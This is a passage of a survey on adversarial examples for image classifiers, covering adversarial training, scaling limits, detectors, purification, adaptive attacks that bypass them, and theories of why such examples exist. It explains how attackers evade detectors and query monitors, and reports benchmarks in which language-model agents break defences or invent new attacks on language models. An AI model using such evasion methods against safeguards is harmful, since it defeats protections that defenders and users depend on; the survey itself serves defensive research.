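For ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the top entry in *VanillaBench* has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. This entry also uses MeanSparse, so the robust figure may be too high. The attacker can change each value by only half as much, so the higher score doesn't mean ImageNet is the easier problem. Training on these larger images may also use shorter attacks to save time. Four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026)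 were trained against three steps of PGD instead of ten.

Robust accuracy depends a good deal on the network's design. VGG13, an old design, reached only 23.08% in the ImageNet tests of the *EasyRobust* toolkit (2025).

### A limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more pictures would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted the results with formulas such as

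loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Better synthetic images reduce E, though not to zero. Even with perfect synthetic images, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder had too many weights and too few training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network less than a third as large, which scored about one point higher. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations to train. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many. Running them would require 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time for 3,000 years.

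To find out what causes the limit, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and got about 64% right. If people labelled the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the limit in the formula.

The team classified 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. Some had become ambiguous, but in 39% the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. On pictures this small, an attack with a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes the object shown, although the usual definition of an attack assumes that it can't. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

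The agreement between the two 90% figures is weak evidence, because the formula extrapolates far beyond any trained network and the human figure comes from three raters who knew the project. The human figure also doesn't measure people's accuracy under attack, since AutoAttack had targeted the network. The invalid pictures are stronger evidence because anyone can inspect them. They show that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, though the exact ceiling remains uncertain.

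### Later work on scale

Wu and colleagues' results fit the prediction of slow gains. Their largest transformer scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the training data and 74.97% after 10,000, so five times as much training added only 2.8 points. The final score is 1.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' record.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks' success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a network's size. That average covers random perturbations, masks and ordinary image corruptions rather than gradient attacks, so it doesn't contradict the slower trend on CIFAR-10.

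The computation needed for adversarial training may grow more slowly than network size, at least for text. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which used spam classifiers, a model ten times larger needed roughly four times as much computation to bring an attack's success rate below 10%, so the defence took a shrinking share of total training computation. This may not hold for images, where the attacker can make much finer changes than swapping words.

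Another option is to use more computation when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make models that take images and text much more robust, if training has prepared them to use the extra computation.

### Lower accuracy and narrow protection

The best CIFAR-10 defence has a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network on the leaderboard. But that ordinary network is much smaller and had no synthetic pictures. *VanillaBench* compared 186 defended models with stronger ordinary ones:

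| Dataset and budget | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, although about half of its comparisons use a similar design because no figure exists for the exact one. Only two defended models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The loss has shrunk on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of defended models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for 2024. Even a few points may be too much for a company that rarely faces attacks, since the defended model would make extra errors on ordinary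 pictures every day.

Adversarial training also protects against only a narrow range of changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, and the three adversarially trained networks labelled 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Fog changes a whole picture by much more than 8/255, so the training had not prepared the networks for it. Fog is an unfavourable example, because adversarial training helps on average across the full set of simulated corruptions.

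Training against attacks measured by one norm gives some protection against attacks measured by others, and the network's design affects how much. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. In networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, this change improved resistance to those attacks, and improved it even more against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes, and ℓ2 attacks.

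### Probabilistic robustness

Robust accuracy does not measure how rare harmful changes are. Zhang and colleagues instead measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that the label stays correct after a random change within the budget. If a picture's label stays correct after 997 of 1,000 random changes, its estimated probabilistic robustness is 99.7%. They argue that many applications only need the risk of a wrong label to stay below an acceptable level.

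The PRBench benchmark covers 229 models and seven image datasets. The table gives results for one small network on CIFAR-10. A random change of up to 0.03 is close to the usual budget of 8/255, and 0.1 is more than three times as large.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Probabilistic, up to 0.03 | Probabilistic, up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 61.7% |
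| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 96.3% |

The ordinary network's results are the best argument for keeping worst-case tests. The network withstands 97.6% of random changes, but AutoAttack fools it on every picture, so a high probabilistic score does not show that a network can resist an attacker. Adversarial training also raised the probabilistic score, whereas training with random noise did not improve robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target random changes.

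That suggestion is incomplete because the probabilistic scores count only pictures that the network labelled correctly before noise was added. Multiplying the scores by clean accuracy gives the share of all pictures that a network gets right under random noise. At 0.03, this is about 93% for the network trained with noise and 84% for the one trained with PGD. At 0.1, it is 78% and 81%. For a factory camera that faces mild sensor noise but no attackers, noise training is the better choice, and it takes a tenth as long as PGD training.

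### Sound and video

The min-max objective also applies to audio and video, where the input x is a waveform or a video clip. For a speech recogniser, L can be the CTC loss that Carlini and Wagner used in their attack. But RobustBench and PRBench test only image classifiers, so their scores don't measure how well adversarial training protects speech or action recognisers.

Computation is a greater obstacle for video. The 90-frame clips in Pony and colleagues' flicker attack contain about 4,400 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and adversarial training would have to attack every clip again on each pass through the data. A speech benchmark would also need an agreed limit on the size of perturbations. A limit in decibels is easy to state, but it does not account for the auditory masking that Qin and colleagues exploited, so two perturbations within the same limit may differ greatly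 in how noticeable they are.

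## Detecting and cleaning attacked inputs

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Checking or cleaning the inputs takes less compute and leaves the classifier unchanged. A detector rejects inputs that seem to have been attacked. Purification processes every input to remove any perturbation before classification. A company can add either one to a model it didn't train.

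### Comparing answers before and after a change

Many perturbations stop working after a small change to the picture. Feature squeezing, a detector that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes simplified copies of each picture, for example with fewer brightness levels, and runs the classifier on the original and every copy. For each copy, it adds up the differences between the copy's class probabilities and the original's.

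Suppose a classifier gives a clean picture 90% "panda" and 10% "gibbon", and gives its simplified copy 88% and 12%. The total difference is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. An attacked picture might go from 5% "panda" and 95% "gibbon" to 70% and 30% when simplified, a total difference of 1.3. The detector rejects any picture whose total difference exceeds a threshold.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, cover part of the picture instead. They slide a dark square across it and compute the entropy of the class probabilities at each position:

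H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

Entropy measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.08 for probabilities of 99% and 1%, and 0.47 for 90% and 10%. The detector averages the entropy over all positions and by default rejects pictures with an average above 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, this detector was right more than 62% of the time in most tests and 96.5% of the time in the best one. If a test contains equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, guessing is right 50% of the time, so 62% is poor. Li and colleagues used nine standard attacks, none designed to evade the detector. Pictures attacked with PGD and three related methods were the hardest to tell from clean ones. This is a serious weakness because PGD is an obvious first choice for an attacker with full access.

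### Looking for unusual activations

Other detectors examine the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers. Lee and colleagues (2018) used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far these activations are from their average for the predicted class, relative to their usual spread:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

Here a is the list of activations, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the activations vary together. Suppose two independent activations each average 10 for pandas, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If both equal 14 for a new picture, the first adds 4² = 16 to d² and the second only 0.8² = 0.64, because 14 is very unusual for the first activation in a panda but ordinary for the second. Related detectors estimate the density of clean training examples around the new input.

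### Compression and diffusion models

JPEG compression can remove part of a perturbation. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, using a network that labelled 79.3% of clean CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. The fast gradient sign method reduced its accuracy to 23.4%, and compressing the attacked pictures raised it to 45.9%. The attack did not account for the compression.

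DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. It first adds noise to the input:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where z is random noise and a sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. With a = 0.96 and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a typical size of 0.2 per value, about three times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows on that scale. The noise swamps the perturbation, and the model restores a plausible clean picture. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content that the classifier needs.

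### Speech and repeated queries

Yang and colleagues proposed using the order of speech in time to detect attacked audio. Their method transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcription. The two normally agree when the recording is clean. A perturbation computed for the whole recording may not work on part of it, so the first part may still give the original words while the full recording gives the attacker's phrase.

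A provider can also watch for the runs of nearly identical queries that many black-box attacks need. In a method Chen, Carlini and Wagner described in 2019, the provider stores an embedding of each query and flags an account if its new queries are too close to many of its earlier ones.

An attacker can respond by spreading queries over many accounts, making larger changes between them or switching to a transfer attack. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that attacks that adjust their steps to stay below the detection threshold could defeat several such monitors.

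### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the optimisation:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + λ · max( D(x + δ) − τ, 0 ).

D is the detector's score, τ is the rejection threshold and λ is the penalty weight. The attack now searches for a picture that gets the target label t and passes the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods using losses designed for each detector.

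Many purifiers cause gradient masking instead. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this by running the real defence forwards but computing the gradient as if the rounding step had left its input unchanged. This works because the rounded picture is close to the original. For defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as in expectation over transformation.

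"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

Developers then began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but often weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences that had undergone such tests. One was the speech detector by Yang and colleagues. An attacker can defeat its check by also making the shortened recording transcribe as the start of the chosen phrase.

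DiffPure is harder to attack because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, each with fresh noise. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim lowered this to about 47% using PGD with averaged gradients. That is better than an ordinary network's 0% but below the roughly 71% that the best adversarially trained networks reached that year.

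The pattern recurred with *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, combined predictions from several of its layers, and reported good robustness without adversarial training. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients. Their adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy to below 15% on both CIFAR-10 (from 62%) and CIFAR-100 (from 48%).

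Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A test against fixed attacks is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works. The count doesn't prove that detection or purification must fail, since researchers choose which defences to attack and tend to pick those with suspicious claims. Testing with standard attack software isn't sufficient either. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a study of how far testers can trust such attacks, warns against using ready-made versions without checking them thoroughly.

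### When compression comes before the attack

Evans and colleagues argue that compression can also help an attacker. In their setting, the attacker alters a picture that has already been compressed and is not compressed again before classification. They found that compressed pictures lie closer to the boundaries between classes, so a perturbation of the same size is more likely to change the label.

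The evidence supports a modest effect. The researchers highlight a CIFAR-100 result in which the fast gradient sign method left 23.4% accuracy on uncompressed pictures and 8.5% on compressed ones. However, their comparison across attack budgets gives the 8.5% figure at a budget of 0.06, where accuracy on uncompressed pictures was 10.0%. At a budget of 0.04, accuracy was 22.8% on uncompressed pictures and 19.5% on compressed ones.

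Compression also causes errors without any attack. In one study, strong JPEG compression alone reduced a network's ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%. This loss of image quality may also explain part of the study's result for an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, whose accuracy under PGD was 41.2% without compression and 36.7% with it.

The order of operations matters when a website relies on compression as a defence. Compressing every upload just before classifying it may remove part of a perturbation. If the website classifies files as they arrive, an attacker can add the perturbation after compressing the picture.

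### A good detector implies a good classifier

Detecting attacked inputs is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it seems, even though a detector doesn't have to work out the correct label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, though the classifier may be too slow to run.

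Robust here means that the system labels the clean picture correctly and that, for every altered version within ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the picture. If it accepts the picture, return its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return that picture's label.

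Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker has changed a panda picture by 4/255. If the detector rejects the result, the search covers every picture within 4/255 of it. The search must find something, because that range includes the original, which the detector accepts. Whatever picture it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts a picture with the wrong label, so the answer must be "panda".

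Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε.

Readers can use this result to check strong claims about detectors. Tramèr compared the published results for 14 detectors with the best classifier he knew of at half the budget. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table shows five of the 14, including detectors by Miller and colleagues (2019), Raghuram and colleagues (2021) and Roth and colleagues (2019).

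| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

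Most of these papers didn't report robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr calculated a cautious minimum. For Raghuram's detector, he started from 100% and subtracted 5% for ordinary misclassifications, 19% for missed attacks and 20% for false alarms, which leaves 56%. In tests on handwritten digits, Raghuram's team let attackers change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 7.

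These claims could all be true only if the developers had made a breakthrough in classification without noticing it. Tramèr considers it more likely that their attacks were too weak. His argument is incomplete, because the classifier it implies may need an enormous search for each picture, and nobody has proved that such slow classifiers are as hard to build as fast ones. Tramèr replies that a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does. The later gains from synthetic pictures complicate this reply, since developers can now use computation to make more data. But the implied classifier uses its extra computation only when it classifies a picture, and there is little evidence that this would improve robustness so much.

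Certified results fit his theorem well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

A claim that passes the check may still be false. Roth's detector passes easily, with 66% against 79%, yet it was among the thirteen defences broken in 2020. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps can't move an input farther than their combined length. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover patch detectors. It also doesn't apply to systems that monitor queries.

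### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even a detector that resists adaptive attacks may be impractical. Suppose it catches 95% of attacked inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and one input in 100,000 is an attack. Out of 10 million inputs:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them;
- 9,999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 99,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are real, or about one in 1,050. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. None of the image detectors in Tramèr's table comes close to that rate, and a research test with a few thousand clean pictures couldn't measure one so low.

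How much this matters depends on the response to an alarm. If a phone asks its owner to look at the camera again, a 1% false alarm rate is tolerable. If a person has to review every flagged upload, reviewers would spend almost all their time on clean files. The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. At a door or login page where one attempt in 100 is an attack, nearly half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

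A 5% miss rate also offers less protection when the attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Those attempts would also raise about 13 alarms, so the detector works better if the provider blocks accounts after repeated alarms.

### Can AI agents break defences?

Adaptive attacks take expert work, which is one reason weak defences survive for a while. AutoAdvExBench measures whether language-model agents can do this work. Carlini, Rando and their co-authors searched a decade of papers for image defences with public code and got 51 implementations running. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to understand.

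The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 pictures and has to alter the pictures within a fixed budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The agents worked through four steps. These are the numbers of real defences for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each one:

1. Run the defence on a picture and get class probabilities: 31 of 51.
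2. Make the whole process differentiable, so that it has a gradient: 22.
3. Carry out a working one-step attack: 13.
4. Extend it to many steps of PGD: 11.

Half of the 40 failures happened at the first step, before the agent tried an attack. None of the agents in the March 2025 tests succeeded on the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The low scores therefore reflect untidy research code at least as much as strong defences. But when the gradient existed and pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found the right fix, and finding it is the part of the task that most needs an expert.

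Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave higher scores in the version they presented at a conference in July 2025.

| Agent | Teaching exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

A success in this benchmark doesn't definitively show that a defence is broken, because the researchers sometimes tested a simplified or poorly configured version. The scores are also more than a year old, and newer agents can do more than apply known methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly wrote and tested new attack algorithms against language models, with full access to the models' weights. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.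 A similar search against image defences seems feasible, since success is easy to measure, but the results on language models don't show how well it would work.

### Is evaluation getting harder?

The benchmark works because the success of an attack on an image classifier is easy to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that research on large language models has lost this advantage. An attack on a classifier has a clear goal and a limit on how much it can change the image, whereas an attacker can send a chat model any text, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answer, but that model can be wrong or open to attack itself. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers can't repeat a test.

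The tests of M-Attack had some of the same problems, since its success rate depended heavily on how similar the judge required the descriptions to be. But separate tests of the same chat model agreed closely, so a closed model can be measured carefully, although the next update may make the result outdated.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections:

- Researchers now work on real security problems instead of toy ones, so slower progress is to be expected. The authors accept that a demonstration of a real vulnerability is useful, but they doubt that anyone can solve the broad problem while the narrow one of small perturbations remains open.
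- A chat model has an easier task than a classifier, since it only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. The authors reply that users can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. They add that methods which look for signs of harmful behaviour inside the model resemble the image detectors that later attacks defeated.
- Several layers of imperfect protection may be enough in practice. The authors agree that layers protect users, but say that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly.
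- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The authors grant that this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the strongest.

The last exchange matters most to a company deciding whether to use a model. If an occasional failure does little harm, resistance to typical attacks is real progress, and the paper's subtitle goes too far. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, only the strongest attack matters, and the history of image defences is good reason to distrust a high score.

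Rando and colleagues also argue that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that experts regularly succeed where existing automated attacks fail. *Claudini* suggests that this gap may be closing, at least for attackers who have the model's weights. For image classifiers, simple programs such as PGD have been far better than people at finding adversarial examples for years.

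## Why adversarial examples exist and what can be proved against them

Thirteen years after Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term, researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reviews six kinds of theory and finds no consensus. The answer affects what a defender should do. More training pictures should help if networks fail because they have seen too few, but not if networks rely on real patterns that people can't see, because the new pictures will contain the same patterns.

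### Nearly linear networks

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear way in which networks add up their inputs, which lets thousands of tiny changes push a score in the same direction. Their clearest evidence comes from a fully linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The one-step attack with a budget of 0.25 raised that rate to 99%.

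The theory also predicts that training on random noise will help little, because random changes mostly cancel out. Networks trained on noisy digits misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many steps are much stronger than attacks with one. If a deep network were linear around each picture, one step would work as well as many, so the network must curve. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that a deep network doesn't have to be fragile. With enough hidden units, its output can stay flat around every training picture and still separate the classes, which is impossible for a linear model. Near-linearity explains how a network can be fragile, but it doesn't explain why training keeps producing fragile networks.

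### Distances in many dimensions

Several papers from 2018 derived the existence of adversarial examples from geometry alone. Suppose images were random points in 3,072 dimensions, following a bell curve with standard deviation s in each dimension. A typical point would lie √3,072 × s ≈ 55s from the centre. If a classifier gets 1% of the points wrong, then at least half of all points lie within 2.33s of the region of errors, whatever its shape. That is about 4% of a typical point's distance from the centre.

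The 2.33 comes from the bell curve, which has 1% of its area more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The classifier does best if all its errors lie beyond a single flat boundary at that distance from the centre. Even then, most points are close to the boundary, because their distance from the centre is spread over thousands of directions, only one of which leads to the boundary.

The mathematics is sound, but real pictures aren't scattered the way it assumes. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) adds that people aren't fooled by these perturbations, so some function must exist that labels the pictures correctly despite them.

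That argument is strong against perturbations computed for networks but weaker as proof that human vision has no such flaws, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may have individual weaknesses that experiments can't easily target.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

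Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are right to use the patterns that attackers exploit, at least by the standard that training sets. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

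and robustly useful if

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose a feature that responds to visible ears averages 0.5 in the direction of the correct label, and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. Another feature, which responds to a faint texture, averages 0.8, but an attacker can lower it by up to 1.1. Under the strongest attack, the ear feature still averages 0.4 in the direction of the correct label, while the texture feature averages 0.3 against it. Ordinary training only rewards agreement with the label on unaltered pictures, so it gives more weight to the texture.

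To test whether such textures exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Add the altered picture to the new training set with the label "cat". A person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

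| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same new class for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned from what people see would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence, because Goh showed that a small part of such a score can come from visible features that leak into the altered pictures.

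The theory also explains transfer attacks, since two networks trained on similar pictures should learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled set. The designs that learned the most from it were also most easily fooled by attacks computed on the original network.

### Are these patterns real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the patterns with only one kind of training. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks in four ways: with labels, by matching different views of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. With robust features, the worst of the four reached 79% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, compared with 31% for the worst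 with non-robust features.

They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training, much like the mark that triggers a backdoor. That comparison goes too far, because a backdoor works through a mark that somebody planted in the training data, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' network recognised unaltered pictures. The two groups mostly disagree about the meaning of "useful", since a pattern can predict labels on new pictures and still be of little help to a network that learns without labels.

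Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. Olivier and colleagues found something similar in speech recognition, where targeted attacks transferred mainly between networks with the same kind of pretraining.

Li and colleagues also challenged a second experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt pictures to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures had produced a fairly robust network. When Li and colleagues tested a network trained this way with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was low under both attacks, so the choice of attack explains little of the disagreement. Li and colleagues note that the routine cropping and flipping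 of training pictures can greatly affect such results.

Some non-robust features may be less strange than they look. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Other adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accepted from the start that such cases exist, and their theory covers many adversarial examples but not all.

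### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust accuracy can require far more training examples than ordinary accuracy. In their model, each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions, and the number of extra examples needed grows roughly as √d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and a typical ImageNet picture has 150,528, so moving from one to the other would multiply that number by √49 = 7.

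Experiments partly support this. Adding synthetic images raised the robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' transformer by 17 percentage points, though Bartoldson and colleagues project that robust accuracy will level off near 90% no matter how many images are added. But the extra data helped networks that were already using adversarial training. CLIP, which learned from an enormous collection of captioned images without adversarial training, remains easy to attack.

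Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is also evidence that a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation. The patterns in their experiment helped a network classify new pictures, which accidental patterns in a small training set wouldn't do.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If networks get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, giving those patterns up should make them less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an artificial problem. With illustrative numbers, it works as follows:

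- One strong input is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time.
- Each of 3,072 weak inputs averages only 0.05 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 1.

A classifier that averages the weak inputs is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.1 can move this average from 0.05 to −0.05, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues showed that no classifier can combine the first one's ordinary accuracy with the second one's robustness, because robust accuracy here is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. For a classifier as accurate as the first, that limit is roughly 5%.

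Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures are different. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes and found that even the closest pair were about 0.21 apart. An attacker who can change each picture by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can make two pictures identical only if they start within 0.063 of each other. So a function exists that labels all these pictures correctly and keeps each label the same under any change of that size. They therefore blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy.

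Their reply refutes the claim that a trade-off is unavoidable on these pictures. It doesn't show how to find the function or that the function would label new pictures correctly, since a function can be perfect on every training picture and still do poorly on others.

The gaps between the pictures also contain images within the attacker's budget that already show an object of another class, as Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid pictures showed. Keeping the old label for those images would be a mistake.

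In an example from Ilyas and colleagues that falls between the two positions, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one. The gap of several points that *VanillaBench* measured between defended and ordinary models therefore reflects current methods, and nobody has proved that it must remain.

### The dimension study

Salvatore and colleagues studied everything that a network would confidently accept as a member of a class, including images that no person would recognise. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c:

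{ x with all D values between 0 and 1, such that p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for input x. To find members of the set for "cat", the researchers start from random noise, change it in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", and stop when that probability passes 90%. They repeat this with new noise and measure how many dimensions the results vary in.

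Their first measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, because the samples vary equally in two directions. The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. These distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. With a limited number of samples this measure comes out too low for large sets, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

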